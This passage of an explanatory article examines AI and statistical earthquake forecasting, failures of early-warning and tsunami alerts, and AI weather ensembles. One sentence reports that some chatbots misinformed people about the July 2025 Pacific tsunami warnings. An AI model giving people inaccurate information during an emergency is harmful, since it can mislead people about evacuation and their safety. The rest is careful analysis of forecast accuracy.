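|---|---|---|
| 2.0 or more | 1,385 of 1,908 | 1,513 of 2,202 |
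| 2.5 or more | 308 of 566 | 337 of 652 |
| 3.0 or more | 38 of 176 | 29 of 128 |
| 3.5 or more | 5 of 57 | 5 of 47 |
| 4.0 or more | 0 of 25 | 0 of 6 |

The network predicted none of the 25 earthquakes that might have worried people. It predicted 73% of earthquakes overall, but people can barely feel most of those. The company could still have truthfully advertised an AI that predicts 73% of earthquakes.

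### The clustering baseline

Random alarms are a low bar. Because earthquakes cluster, a method can beat them simply by sounding an alarm after every earthquake. A new method should therefore also beat a model that knows about clustering and nothing else. The usual choice is the epidemic-type aftershock sequence model, or ETAS, which agencies in California, Italy, Japan, New Zealand and Switzerland have adopted for official forecasts. It is a statistical model with a handful of parameters and no neural network. Without its map component, the expected rate of earthquakes at time t is

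λ(t) = μ + Σ k(mᵢ) g(t − tᵢ)

Here μ is a constant background rate, and the sum adds a contribution from each past earthquake. The term k rises steeply with that earthquake's magnitude mᵢ, and g shrinks as time passes.

A few papers show why the baseline matters. In 2018 Phoebe DeVries and colleagues at Harvard and Google reported in *Nature* that deep learning could predict where aftershocks would occur far better than the classical stress calculation. According to Temblor's *Forecasting aftershocks*, the journal's own news coverage said that AI "nails" such predictions. Mignan and Broccardo showed in 2019 that a model with two parameters was just as accurate as the neural network, so the stress calculation had been a weak baseline.

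Because large earthquakes are rare, a useless model can also look accurate. In the worked example's region, a program that always predicts "no earthquake" is right in 99.995% of weeks. According to Mousavi and colleagues, most AI forecasts have not gone through the standardized tests that official forecasts have.

Stockman, Lawson and Werner (2024) built such a test in *EarthquakeNPP* for neural point processes, networks that learn from past sequences how earthquakes trigger one another. An earlier test had used Japanese data and left out the months around the magnitude 9.0 earthquake of 2011 as an outlier. It had also alternated training and test periods, so the networks could learn from aftershocks what had happened just before them. Stockman and colleagues used California data, training the networks on earlier years and testing them on later ones. None of the five networks outperformed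 ETAS overall.

The networks did best in quiet periods and worst during large earthquake sequences, when people most need a forecast. Stockman and colleagues attribute this to the networks' design. None of the five accounted for the magnitude of past earthquakes as ETAS does, and some considered as few as 20 past events. ETAS has faults too, and at first underestimated the aftershocks of a magnitude 7.2 earthquake in 2010.

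In *Scaling-law-informed neural point processes for earthquake sequence forecasting*, Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2026) fed the output of ETAS into a neural network. On the Italian sequence of 2016 and 2017, the combined model was better than ETAS alone at forecasting when earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more would occur, as long as it also received data on smaller ones. It was not consistently better at forecasting magnitude.

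QuakeGen is a diffusion model, the type of AI behind many image generators. It turns random noise step by step into a map of forecast earthquakes, and repeated runs give an ensemble of forecasts. Zhu (2026), in *Earthquake Aftershock Forecasting using Conditional Generative Models*, found that it outperformed the simpler model behind USGS aftershock forecasts because it captured how aftershocks line up along a fault. It matched ETAS on daily forecasts for two areas of Southern California.

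These are real advances in forecasting earthquake activity, but the gain over simple clustering is still far too small to raise a probability below 1% to the level a prediction needs.

### The trial in China

The best-known recent claim about AI earthquake forecasting comes from researchers at the University of Texas at Austin, who entered a competition in China to forecast earthquakes a week ahead. According to UT Austin's *AI-Driven Earthquake Forecasting Shows Promise in Trials*, their algorithm "correctly predicted 70% of earthquakes" over 30 weeks, with 14 hits, eight false warnings and one miss.

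The algorithm predicted 14 of the 15 earthquakes, which is 93%, not 70%, and 14 of its 22 warnings, or 64%, came true. The 70% is most likely the share of weeks it got right. If each hit, false warning and miss took up one week, the other seven of the 30 weeks were quiet and the algorithm rightly gave no warning. Adding these to the 14 hits gives 21 correct weeks out of 30, or 70%.

The Bureau of Economic Geology's *Bureau Team Wins International Earthquake Forecasting Competition* (2023) defines the target as any earthquake of magnitude 3.5 or more. On the same reading, 15 of the 30 weeks had one, so anyone who forecast an earthquake every week would have been right half the time. The algorithm gave a warning in 14 of the 15 weeks with an earthquake and in eight of the 15 without, a likelihood ratio of 1.75. A warning thus raised the probability of an earthquake from 50% to 64%, a probability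 gain of about 1.3.

This is a little unfair to the algorithm, since a hit also had to be close to the right place and magnitude. But "close" to the right place meant within about 200 miles, and a circle with that radius is larger than Italy. A clustering model would also have put its forecasts near recent activity, and the university did not report comparing the algorithm with one.

Luck is also hard to rule out. If the 22 warnings had fallen on random weeks, they would have caught at least 14 of the 15 earthquake weeks about 2% of the time. That would be decent evidence for a single entrant, but there were about 600 entrants, and roughly ten would do as well by guessing at random. However, the team came second in 2021 and first in 2022, which counts against pure luck.

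The algorithm could also have learned from coincidences in its training data. It was a random forest, which combines the votes of many simple decision trees, according to the team's abstract, *An AI-Assisted Real-Time Earthquake Forecasting Case Study in China*. The researchers trained it on statistical features of signals recorded over five years. At the trial's rate, those years would contain only about 130 weeks with an earthquake, so few that some features will probably match the earthquakes by accident.

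Still, the trial's great strength was that the forecasts came before the earthquakes, so the researchers could not adjust the algorithm to fit the results. They also said they did not know whether it would work elsewhere.

### Patterns found after the earthquake

Most other claims lack that strength. Társilo Girona of the University of Alaska Fairbanks (UAF) and Kyriaki Drymoni of the Ludwig Maximilian University of Munich published one such claim in *Nature Communications* in August 2024. They also used a random forest to look for abnormal activity before two known earthquakes, at Anchorage in 2018 and Ridgecrest, California, in 2019. According to the UAF Geophysical Institute's *UAF scientist's method could give months' warning of major earthquakes*, they found about three months of unusual small earthquakes across 15% to 25% of each region. About three months before the Anchorage earthquake,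 their calculated probability of a major earthquake within 30 days jumped to about 80%.

If the figure stayed near that level, the forecast was wrong for two months before it was right. If forecasts are well calibrated, events given an 80% chance happen about 80% of the time, so two such forecasts in a row would both fail only 4% of the time.

A bigger problem is that, by Bayes' rule, a probability of 80% requires very strong evidence. If an earthquake of this size hits the region once every 20 years, the likelihood ratio must be nearly 1,000, so the algorithm could flag an ordinary month only about once in 80 years. Two earthquakes and a few decades of data can't establish a false-alarm rate that low. The university's account mentions no comparison with a clustering model. A month after publication, the earthquake scientists Judith Hubbard and Kyle Bradley asked in *Earthquake Insights*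 whether the model predicts large earthquakes and answered "Maybe not."

Karimpouli, Martínez-Garzón and colleagues (2026) were more careful to include failures in *Preparatory phase of large earthquakes illuminated by unsupervised categorization*. They let an algorithm sort clusters of small earthquakes into categories without telling it which clusters had come before a large earthquake. The algorithm found an unusual category before L'Aquila, the 2014 Iquique earthquake in Chile and the 2023 Kahramanmaraş earthquake in Turkey, but none before Amatrice or the 2024 Noto earthquake in Japan.

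The researchers chose the first three earthquakes because they already knew of unusual activity before them. They also tried five sorting algorithms on the Turkish data and found that only two gave categories that made physical sense. This is reasonable in exploratory work, but it raises the same problem as the 16 radon windows. Three out of five earthquakes gives a rough estimate of how often the pattern comes before a large earthquake. The likelihood ratio also requires an estimate of how often the pattern appears when no large earthquake follows, which the study doesn't give.

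Laboratory results are stronger because researchers can repeat the event. Kyoto University's *Can AI help us predict earthquakes?* (2025) describes machine learning that predicted slips on a meter-scale artificial fault. The university presents this as a step toward forecasting in nature, where faults are far more complicated and large earthquakes may be a century apart.

Methods that don't use machine learning also produce doubtful precursors. In 2023 Quentin Bletery and Jean-Mathieu Nocquet reported in *Science* that faults seem to start slipping about two hours before a large earthquake. They had added up GPS records from before 90 earthquakes and found a faint movement that grew until the rupture. Random errors normally cancel out when many records are added up, but Hubbard and Bradley pointed out that neighboring GPS stations share some errors, which do not cancel. When they removed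 this shared noise, the signal disappeared. They examined a new defense of the data in July 2024, but the claim remains a poor basis for any warning.

### What machine learning does well

Machine learning is much better at finding earthquakes that have already happened than at predicting future ones. Zhu reports that neural networks now detect earthquakes and time their waves about as reliably as a human analyst. The small earthquakes they add to catalogs of recorded earthquakes show the shape of active faults in much finer detail.

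When a swarm shook the Greek island of Santorini in early 2025, Margarita Segou of the British Geological Survey ran the recordings through QuakeFlow, a machine-learning system from Stanford. She found 1,500 smaller earthquakes beginning in December 2024, before activity rose sharply on January 26, according to Eco-Business' *AI is shaking up the hidden world of earthquake forecasting*. The larger shocks came in pulses, typically a magnitude 4, then a 5, then another 4, until the swarm died down. The analysis helped scientists understand the swarm, but it could not show in January whether a much larger earthquake was coming. Richer earthquake catalogs have so far improved statistical forecasting models only a little.

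A more complete catalog can also look like an anomaly. Earthquakes generally become about ten times as common with each one-unit drop in magnitude, so a small improvement in detection adds many events. In Southern California, better instruments lowered the magnitude above which the catalog is complete from 3.25 to 1.8. At that rate, the catalog grows nearly thirtyfold without any change underground. An agency that installs a new AI detector will see an apparent swarm if it compares the new counts with the old ones.

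Missing records can also look like a change in seismic activity. In 2009 the USGS changed its policy on collecting global data, and Stockman and colleagues note that a widely used dataset for Japan contains only earthquakes above magnitude 4 from then on. A program that didn't account for this would detect a sudden drop in earthquakes. Similarly, the shaking from a large earthquake hides small aftershocks for a few hours. This makes the proportion of large events seem to rise, and some researchers treat such a rise as a sign of growing stress on a fault.

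These artifacts especially matter for Girona and Drymoni's method because most of the unrest they found was below magnitude 1.5, where catalogs are least stable. Anyone who wants to treat a rise in small earthquakes as a precursor should first run the same detector over the older recordings and count only earthquakes large enough for the network to have detected throughout the period. They also need to know when the agency last changed its software, sensors or reporting rules.

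## How wrong can the first automatic reading of an earthquake or tsunami be?

Earthquake early warning software has to estimate an earthquake's position and size from a few seconds of recording, rather than from precursors. On August 24, 2026, a research institute in Chengdu, in southwest China, warned phone users across the country of a magnitude 7.7 earthquake that was really a 4.7. On October 16, Japan's national weather agency warned of a magnitude 9.9, when the real earthquake was a 6.9 in Russia. Both estimates were three magnitude units too high, which corresponds to about 32,000 times the actual energy.

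Underestimates attract less attention than overestimates and can do more harm. In February 2023, Google's phone-based system estimated the magnitude of a 7.8 earthquake in Türkiye at less than 5 and sent its strongest alert to only a few hundred phones.

### From the first waves to a magnitude

P waves travel at about 7 kilometers per second, according to *What Is an Earthquake Early Warning?*, a chapter of a Japanese guidebook. When a P wave reaches the first station, the recording shows only that there is probably an earthquake somewhere near it. Suppose the wave reaches a second station two seconds later. The earthquake must be about 14 kilometers closer to the first station than to the second, but it could be anywhere along a curve of positions that fit. Each further station adds another curve, and the earthquake lies where they cross. Latitude, longitude, depth and starting time are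 all unknown, so the software needs at least four arrival times to work them out. With fewer, it has to assume values for some of these unknowns.

The software then estimates the magnitude from how far the ground moved. Because waves weaken as they travel, it has to correct for distance. The traditional formula of the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA) for shallow earthquakes is

M = log₁₀ A + 1.73 log₁₀ Δ − 0.83

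where A is the largest movement of the ground in thousandths of a millimeter and Δ is the distance in kilometers. A movement of a tenth of a millimeter gives a magnitude of 4.6 if the earthquake was 100 kilometers away, but 6.4 if it was 1,000 kilometers away. Early warning programs use other formulas, designed for the first seconds of a recording, but they correct for distance too. A mistake about position therefore becomes a mistake about size.

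The software uses the earthquake's position and magnitude to calculate how strongly each area will shake. Japan warns the public when the calculated shaking reaches "lower 5" on a scale that goes up to 7. It also issues more sensitive alerts, called forecasts, mainly for businesses. The JMA (2024) counted 298 public warnings and 17,485 forecasts between October 2007 and March 2024.

The software repeats all this as data arrive. Later estimates are usually better because more stations have recorded the waves and each recording is longer. With a large earthquake, the first estimate may also come before the earthquake has finished. A rupture spreads along a fault at roughly 3 kilometers per second. A magnitude 5 is over in a second or two, but a magnitude 7.8 can take more than a minute and a magnitude 9 several minutes. Seismologists have argued for two decades about whether the final size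 can be predicted at all from the first seconds. In Japan's magnitude 9.0 earthquake of March 2011, the estimate was 7.2 when the public warning went out and still only 8.1 about two minutes later.

Large overestimates mostly come from bad data or faulty software, so engineers can look for them, but underestimates of giant earthquakes come from the nature of the earthquakes themselves. CORDIS's *Revolutionising earthquake early warning with AI*, the European Union's description of a research project, calls these underestimates systematic and says they have fundamental causes.

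### Seventeen seconds in Sichuan

The Chengdu institute, known in English as the Institute of Care-Life, published its successive estimates when it apologized, and Global Times' *False alarm* (2026) reported them. The last column of the table assumes a shallow earthquake and S waves moving at 4 kilometers per second.

| Seconds after the earthquake began | Estimated magnitude | Difference from the official 4.7 | Distance S waves had traveled |
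|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7.7 | +3.0 | 20 km |
| 6 | 6.4 | +1.7 | 24 km |
| 7 | 3.7 | −1.0 | 28 km |
| 8 | 4.1 | −0.6 | 32 km |
| 16 | 3.9 | −0.8 | 64 km |

Waiting two more seconds would have prevented the alarm. But if the earthquake had really been a magnitude 7.7, an alert at seven seconds instead of five would have come too late for people between 20 and 28 kilometers away, nearly doubling the area without any warning.

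Most recipients were much farther away. According to the China Earthquake Administration (2026), the institute's alert went to users nationwide, on three brands of phone and on children's watches. S waves take more than four minutes to travel 1,000 kilometers, so the institute could have alerted people near the epicenter at once and held the distant alerts for ten seconds with almost no loss of safety. It might not have needed to send the distant alerts at all. Xu Xiwei, a geologist at the China University of Geosciences in Beijing, told *China Newsweek*, in an interview republished in Upstream News' *The Worst False Alert in 15 Years* (2026), that even a real magnitude 7.7 earthquake would do little damage 500 or 1,000 kilometers away.

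The government's own network sent an alert after six seconds, to more than 10 million users in the surrounding area. The administration did not give the magnitude in that alert, so we can't tell whether its first reading was any better, but it did limit the alert to people who might feel the shaking. (The two sides also dispute whether the institute had any right to send an alert.)

The institute said, correctly, that some deviation is inevitable when software makes an estimate before the earthquake is over, but this hardly explains what the institute called its largest error in 15 years. Xu suspected that too little data was the cause. He said that accuracy depends on the model, the density of stations and the length of the recording, though he did not know the institute's model in detail.

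A wrong position alone is unlikely to explain the error. Under the Japanese formula, the software would have had to place the earthquake more than 50 times too far away to add three units of magnitude. A false reading of ground movement from one or two stations seems more likely to me, but the institute was still investigating when it apologized. Neither its explanation nor Xu's mentioned machine learning.

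### Bad data from Nevada

In December 2025, ShakeAlert sent a false warning of an earthquake in Nevada to people as far away as San Francisco. Graff (2025), in *After False Earthquake Alert, Lawmakers Demand Answers on How It Was Sent*, reported that at least four stations in Nevada had registered shaking. The Nevada Seismological Laboratory preliminarily attributed the error to a faulty power system at one of them. Angie Lux of the Berkeley Seismology Lab said the fault had disrupted the station's data transmission. She also said the warning was the system's first mistaken one since public alerts began in October 2019.

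Warning systems usually guard against one broken sensor by requiring several stations to agree. ShakeAlert's EPIC program requires only four, so four bad stations can defeat this protection. The rule works only if stations fail independently, and those that share equipment, communications or software may fail together. A power fault at one station doesn't explain why three others registered shaking.

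The AI Incident Database lists the warning as a failure of an AI system (*Incident 1303*), but nothing in the published explanations involves machine learning.

### Japan's magnitude 9.9

At 12:38 p.m. on October 16, 2026, a magnitude 6.9 earthquake struck about 160 kilometers beneath Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. Two minutes later the JMA warned a large part of Japan, from the north to the center, to expect strong shaking. According to Xinhua's *Japan weather agency apologizes for mistakenly issuing "9.9-magnitude" earthquake warning* (2026), the system forecast shaking of up to 7, the top of Japan's intensity scale. The strongest shaking recorded was 1, in Hakodate. CNA's *Japan retracts mistaken magnitude 9.9 quake alert* (2026) reported that the warning set off alarms on millions of phones. It also stopped some trains. The agency withdrew it after eight minutes. Metropolis Japan's *Japan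 9.9 Earthquake Alert Retracted After System Error* (2026) called it the first public warning the agency had ever canceled.

The agency's second report, which TECH+ (2026) summarized, showed three different positions for the earthquake on one map. The first was the real one, near Kamchatka. The software used the second position to calculate the magnitude. Li and Chen (2026), reporting for Xinhua, wrote that this position was farther from Japan than the real earthquake. The software's formula was meant for earthquakes in and around Japan, and the great distance pushed the result up to 9.9. The software then calculated the shaking as if an earthquake of that size had struck at the third position, in the Kuril Islands, much closer to Japan.

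In November the agency announced that it had fixed two faults, according to News On Japan's *Japan Meteorological Agency Fixes System After False M9.9 Earthquake Alert*. A programming defect had allowed the two calculations to use different positions, and a mistake during an update had stopped the system from excluding sources far from the stations. Both were ordinary software faults that did not involve machine learning.

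A simple upper limit on magnitude could have stopped the warning, since the largest earthquake ever recorded, in Chile in 1960, had a magnitude of 9.5. After a false forecast in 2016, the JMA (2016) had announced that it would set such a limit and exclude impossibly large ground movements. Either the limit was above 9.9 or it did not apply to this calculation. If the software had only lowered the estimate to 9.5, it would still have forecast violent shaking. An impossible value should make the software reject the whole estimate, because whatever produced it has probably affected the other numbers too.

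### Where earlier errors came from

Japan has published unusually frank accounts of its mistakes. In August 2009, a contractor updating one station's software also altered the part used for early warning, without telling the Japan Meteorological Agency (JMA). The station then sent exaggerated readings, and a false public warning followed the next morning (JMA, 2009). In a September 2009 statement, the agency said it would test the entire system after any change, not just the changed part. In 2026, an update error contributed to the 9.9 reading.

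Equipment faults caused two other errors. In August 2013, a faulty relay station put the wrong times on data from a seabed sensor, and further processing turned the data into strong noise. As a result, Japan's public warning gave a magnitude of 7.8 for a magnitude 2.3 earthquake. In 2016, a power supply failed at a single station near Tokyo, which led to a forecast of the most violent shaking over a wide area, but no public warning. Public warnings need data from at least two stations, while forecasts need only one because factories use them to stop machinery quickly.

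The software has also misinterpreted correct readings. On July 30, 2020, it placed a magnitude 5.8 earthquake about 450 kilometers from its true position and estimated its magnitude at 7.3, according to BloombergQuint's *'Overstated Magnitude' Caused Quake Alert That Set Tokyo on Edge*. The warning covered Tokyo and 14 other prefectures, but the JMA (2020) recorded no shaking on its scale.

In June 2024 the Japan Meteorological Agency's (JMA) software briefly put a magnitude 6.0 earthquake on the Noto Peninsula at 7.4. This single error lowered the agency's accuracy score for the month. Noguchi, a JMA official, traced it to a wrong estimate of the earthquake's position. As a result, the software calculated too late an arrival time for the S waves and measured these large waves as if they were P waves. The agency has considered adding a check that compares horizontal with vertical movement,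 since S waves mostly shake the ground sideways.

A safeguard against out-of-range readings can itself cause errors. In August 2025, some seabed readings went outside their permitted range, and the software held the last acceleration value for several seconds. The software calculates ground movement by adding up acceleration twice, so a constant acceleration a produces a movement of ½at² after t seconds. An acceleration of 0.01 meters per second squared gives 8 centimeters after four seconds. According to the JMA (2025), this raised the estimated magnitude of a 4.6 earthquake to 6.4 in some of the 17 updates. The agency corrected only the permitted range and put the sensors back into service a week later.

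### Phones as seismometers

Google's system uses the motion sensors in Android phones. When many phones in one area start shaking at about the same time, a central server estimates the earthquake's location and size and sends alerts to phones farther away. A single phone is a poor seismometer, but there are a great many phones, including in countries with few seismic stations.

On February 6, 2023, a magnitude 7.8 earthquake struck Türkiye and Syria at 4:17 a.m., followed later that day by one of magnitude 7.5. Together they killed more than 55,000 people. Google told the BBC in 2025 that its alert system had estimated the first earthquake's magnitude at between 4.5 and 4.9. The system sent 469 of its strongest alerts, which override a phone's silent mode, although about 10 million people were close enough to need one. About half a million people got a weaker notification, which doesn't wake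 a sleeping person.

Google's researchers later changed the algorithm and reran it on the 2023 data. The new version would have sent 10 million of the strongest alerts. That is encouraging, but they already knew which earthquake they had to get right, so the next large earthquake was a better test.

The next well-known success came in Venezuela in June 2026, when phones received alerts seconds before the shaking from two powerful earthquakes. In the news coverage collected in OECD's *Google's Android AI System Issues Early Earthquake Alerts in Venezuela*, some outlets reported millions of recipients and others thousands. None of the summaries gives the system's first magnitude estimate or shows how many people took cover in time. The system can therefore deliver timely alerts for large earthquakes, but the coverage doesn't show whether it still underestimates their magnitude.

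Richard Allen of the University of California, Berkeley, and colleagues at Google reported in *Science* in 2025 that only three of 1,279 alerts from Google's phone-based earthquake warning system had been false. Thunderstorms caused two, and a mass notification that made many phones vibrate caused the third. In February 2025, after the study period, Google apologized for a false alert in Brazil and switched the system off there.

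The OECD's monitor classifies Google's system as AI because it analyzes sensor data in real time and issues warnings automatically. ShakeAlert's template matching and fixed formulas would also meet that definition, so the label doesn't establish that a machine-learning model made the estimate in either Türkiye or Venezuela.

### Why the first tsunami warning depends on the earthquake

The first tsunami warning uses the earthquake's position, depth and magnitude, because measurements of the wave often come too late for the nearest coast. In Japan, the software looks up these three values in a database of about 100,000 tsunamis that the JMA has simulated in advance, and takes the predicted height for each stretch of coast.

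The first magnitude estimate leaves out much of what determines the height of a tsunami. A fault that lifts the seabed moves far more water than one that slides sideways, and the estimate doesn't show which occurred. In December 2024, a magnitude 7.0 earthquake off northern California led to a tsunami warning within minutes. The fault had mostly moved sideways, and the US center canceled the warning about an hour later. An earthquake can also set off an underwater landslide, which may create another large wave.

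Errors in magnitude matter even when the warning center has identified the type of fault correctly. The distance a fault slips is roughly proportional to 10^(M/2), where M is the magnitude, and the initial height of the wave grows with it. A magnitude estimate that is 1.1 units too low therefore makes the predicted wave about 3.5 times too small.

### Japan's forecasts in 2011

Japan made an error of exactly that size on March 11, 2011. Three minutes after the earthquake, the JMA estimated a magnitude of 7.9 and forecast waves of 6 meters in Miyagi prefecture and 3 meters in Iwate and Fukushima. The actual magnitude was 9.0. The JMA's quick method relied on relatively rapid ground vibrations, which hardly increase once an earthquake is larger than about magnitude 8. A slower method would normally have corrected the estimate within about 15 minutes, but the shaking had exceeded the measuring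 range of most of the instruments it needed in Japan.

At 3:14 p.m., 28 minutes after the earthquake, the agency used readings from offshore buoys to raise its forecast to at least 10 meters for Miyagi and 6 meters for the other two prefectures. At about 3:30, it raised the forecast for those two to at least 10 meters as well. By then the tsunami had reached parts of the coast, and many people had lost power and never received the new forecast.

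Early measurements added to the false reassurance, because some stations reported a first wave of only 20 centimeters long before the largest waves came. Since 2013 the JMA has avoided both kinds of misleading number. When an earthquake may be larger than magnitude 8 and its size is still uncertain, the first warning describes the expected waves as "huge" or "high" without giving heights. While a major warning is in force, the agency also reports small early waves as "under observation" instead of publishing their height.

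Describing the wave in words leaves out some information, since a town with a 15-meter wall can't tell whether the wall is high enough. But the agency does not have that information in the first three minutes, and in 2011 it published a number without it.

### Chile's all-clear in 2010

In 2010, Chile canceled a tsunami warning too soon. A magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off the coast at 3:34 a.m. on February 27. The navy's oceanographic service issued a tsunami warning 17 minutes later but canceled it at 4:56. Officials had disagreed about whether the epicenter was on land or at sea, and the first tide-gauge readings looked small. President Michelle Bachelet then told the public that there was no tsunami. Some towns had already flooded, and more large waves struck after the cancellation. The tsunami killed more than 150 people.

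The decision to overrule the automatic reading was more to blame here than the reading itself. The earthquake's size and its position near the coast were enough to justify a warning. A few low readings were not enough to end it, because the first wave of a tsunami is often not the largest, and waves can become trapped in a bay and return for hours. An all-clear requires different evidence from a warning, and that evidence takes much longer to collect.

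### The Pacific warnings of July 2025

On July 30, 2025, local time, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake off Kamchatka set off warnings around the Pacific, from Japan and Hawaii to Chile. The first estimates were again too low. The JMA began with a magnitude of 8.0 and an advisory for waves of up to 1 meter. More than an hour after the earthquake, it raised the magnitude to 8.7 and the expected wave height to 3 meters. Japanese authorities advised about 2 million people to evacuate. Some chatbots misinformed people about the warnings around the Pacific.

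The highest wave measured in Japan was about 1.4 meters, and the highest in Hawaii was about 1.7. Waves of several meters flooded the Russian port of Severo-Kurilsk, close to the epicenter. For most of the Pacific, the tsunami was real but smaller than people had feared, so it is hard to classify as either a hit or a false alarm. Japan's first advisory was closer to the eventual height than its later warning, even though the warning used a more accurate magnitude. An accurate magnitude is necessary for a good tsunami forecast but does not guarantee one.

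### What machine learning and satellite signals add

Ordinary fiber-optic internet cables can serve as long lines of earthquake sensors, because shaking changes how tiny imperfections in the glass reflect light. Theresa Sawi of the USGS and colleagues trained a machine-learning model on years of data from strainmeters, instruments that measure how rock deforms, and applied it to cables in Humboldt County, California. Phelan (2026) reports in *The Government's Earthquake Warning System Has a 30% Accuracy Rate* that the model correctly identified earthquakes of magnitude 5.4 and above in about 79% of cases from four seconds of data, compared with 30% for ShakeAlert.

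The comparison was about judging an earthquake's size within four seconds, so it doesn't show that 70% of ShakeAlert's warnings were wrong, although the article's headline suggests this. The article also doesn't make clear whether 30% is a hit rate or the share of positive results that were correct. A magnitude 5.4 earthquake stops rupturing within a few seconds, so the result is good evidence that a learned model can measure a completed rupture faster. It doesn't solve the problem of judging the size of a magnitude 9 earthquake that has minutes left to grow.

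For giant earthquakes, satellite positioning is more promising, because the permanent ground movement it measures keeps growing with magnitude. Japanese researchers replayed the 2011 data and found that this method, which needs no machine learning, would have given a magnitude of about 8.7 in under five minutes. That estimate would have raised the tsunami forecasts more than 20 minutes before the agency did.

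A group in France has trained a neural network on an even faster signal. A giant earthquake moves so much rock that it slightly changes the local pull of gravity, and this change travels at the speed of light. The network could track the growth of the 2011 earthquake in recordings made before the seismic waves arrived. The signal is too faint to help with smaller earthquakes. The project aims to add this network to Peru's warning system, alongside two others that use seismic waves and satellite positioning, but the CORDIS description includes no results from live operation.

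Satellite signals can also reveal the tsunami itself. A tsunami pushes up the air above it, and the disturbance reaches the upper atmosphere, where it slightly delays signals from navigation satellites. NASA's experimental GUARDIAN system uses AI to help find these delays. In July 2025 it flagged the Kamchatka tsunami 30 to 40 minutes before the waves reached Hawaii. This method is useful for distant coasts but too slow for the nearest one, because the disturbance takes several minutes to reach the upper atmosphere. For nearby coasts, Japan has laid a network of 150 seabed stations, which its operator expects to detect some tsunamis up to 20 minutes earlier than before.

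### Which checks would have worked, and how long they take

Most of the checks that would have stopped the false alerts use data the software already has, so they take almost no time. The delays in the table are rough estimates based on wave speeds and the published timelines, except the 2 to 12 seconds for Japan's seabed sensors, which the agency calculated.

| Error | Check that would have caught it | Added delay |
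|---|---|---|
| Chengdu, 2026 | Wait until two successive estimates agree within half a unit | 3 seconds |
| ShakeAlert, 2025 | Reject damaged data; check that neighboring stations are shaking too | Almost none for the first; a few seconds for the second |
| Japan, 2026 | Reject magnitudes above 9.5; require one position for both calculations | Almost none |
| Japan, 2024 | Compare horizontal with vertical movement | Almost none |
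| Japan, 2020 | Require a second method to confirm strong shaking | Possibly most of the warning time |
| Japan, 2013 | Switch off the suspect seabed sensors | 2 to 12 seconds for earthquakes nearby |
| Türkiye, 2023 | Measure permanent ground movement as the rupture grows | Tens of seconds |
| Japan's tsunami forecast, 2011 | Use satellite positioning for the magnitude | Under 5 minutes |
| Chile's all-clear, 2010 | Keep the warning until many gauges have stayed low | Hours of further evacuation |

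The JMA (2013) reported the delay for the seabed sensors. It switched off all five sensors in the affected group while it repaired the software, accepting about a month of slower warnings for earthquakes near them in exchange for fewer false warnings elsewhere.

Confirming a warning with a second method is the most powerful check, but it can also take away the most warning time. Since 2018 Japan has also used PLUM, which forecasts shaking without using the earthquake's position or magnitude. It predicts that places within about 30 kilometers of a station will shake about as strongly as the station has already measured. If PLUM had to confirm every warning, neither the 2020 alert nor the 9.9 would have gone out. But S waves cross 30 kilometers in under eight seconds, so genuine warnings that waited for PLUM would seldom give people longer than that. The agency therefore combines the two methods'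 forecasts, which helps it catch strong shaking that the first method misses but doesn't allow it to use PLUM to block a false alarm.

A sensible compromise is to require more checks before alerting people farther from the epicenter. People nearby have no time to spare, so they should get the first credible estimate. For people hundreds of kilometers away, the software can wait for more stations, a second estimate or PLUM, and still warn them well before the waves arrive. This rule would have kept the Chengdu alert off most of the phones that received it.

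None of the plausibility limits helps detect an underestimate. Software can reject a magnitude of 9.9 because no earthquake that large has ever been recorded, but it has no such reason to reject an estimate of 4.9 made in the first seconds of a magnitude 7.8 earthquake.

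## What does it mean when an AI weather model shows an extreme, or shows nothing?

Weather forecasters also have to judge surprising output from software, but they can run a forecast dozens of times to see how often the result recurs. Several leading global weather models now use machine learning for the entire forecast, unlike most of the earthquake and tsunami systems above.

### How an AI model learns from past weather

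A physics-based weather model starts from an estimate of the current state of the atmosphere and uses equations for the movement of air, heat and moisture to calculate what comes next. An AI model starts from the same kind of estimate but uses patterns learned from past weather instead of those equations. It usually learns these patterns from ERA5, a reconstruction of recent decades of global weather by the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF). In training, the model takes the weather at one past moment and calculates the weather several hours later. The training software then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the difference between the result and ERA5, and repeats this across the whole archive. To forecast ten days ahead, the model makes a series of these short forecasts, each starting from the result of the previous one.

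The first successful AI models gave a single forecast, and engineers trained them to make the average squared error as small as possible. This flattens extremes. Suppose a storm has a 10% chance of turning inland. If it does, tomorrow's peak wind will be 120 mph, and if it doesn't, 40 mph. The forecast with the smallest average squared error is the mean:

0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 120 = 48 mph

Suppose the wind will reach either 40 mph, with a 90% chance, or 120 mph, with a 10% chance. A forecast of the mean, 48 mph, has an average squared error of 576, compared with 640 for a forecast of 40 mph and 5,760 for one of 120 mph. The best-scoring forecast is therefore a wind speed that cannot happen, and anyone who reads it will miss the risk of a destructive storm.

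The training score also covers the whole globe, as *NWP-based deep learning for tropical cyclone intensity prediction* (2025) points out, so a model can score well and still handle rare local extremes badly. Tropical cyclones, which include hurricanes and typhoons, occupy only about 0.5% of the grid points in global climate simulations.

### From an ensemble to a probability

An ensemble avoids the averaging problem because each member is one complete possible future, in which the storm either turns inland at full strength or doesn't. Physics-based ensembles start each member from slightly different conditions. Google DeepMind's GenCast instead starts from random noise, as the aftershock model QuakeGen does. DeepMind's newer model, FGN, combines four separately trained networks and adds random variations inside each.

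Engineers trained FGN on a score for the whole set of members, the continuous ranked probability score. It is the average distance between the members and what happened, minus half the average distance between members. Lower is better. In the storm example, an ensemble with one member in ten at 120 mph scores 7.2 on average, a single forecast of 40 mph scores 8, and the 48 mph forecast scores 14.4, so leaving out the storm now makes the score worse. But a website that publishes only the ensemble's mean will still show 48 mph.

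The simplest way to get a probability is to count the ensemble members that show the event. If 2 of 50 members show a destructive storm reaching a city on Friday, the raw probability is 4%.

But fifty members are a small sample. Even if the model is perfect, a count of 2 is compatible with a true chance from about 0.5% to 14%. If the true chance is 4%, about 13% of 50-member ensembles will contain no storm at all (0.96⁵⁰). AI models make larger ensembles practical, because a trained model can produce a forecast in minutes on a single graphics processor. With 1,000 members, if 4% of them showed the storm, the range would narrow to about 3% to 5%. Extra members don't help with errors that all the members share, though.

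To correct for shared errors, forecasters need the model's record of past forecasts. Suppose they find 600 in which about 2 of 50 members showed a destructive storm, and the storm arrived in 48 of those cases. They should then report an 8% chance instead of 4%. If the storm arrived in only six cases, they should report 1%.

### Checking calibration

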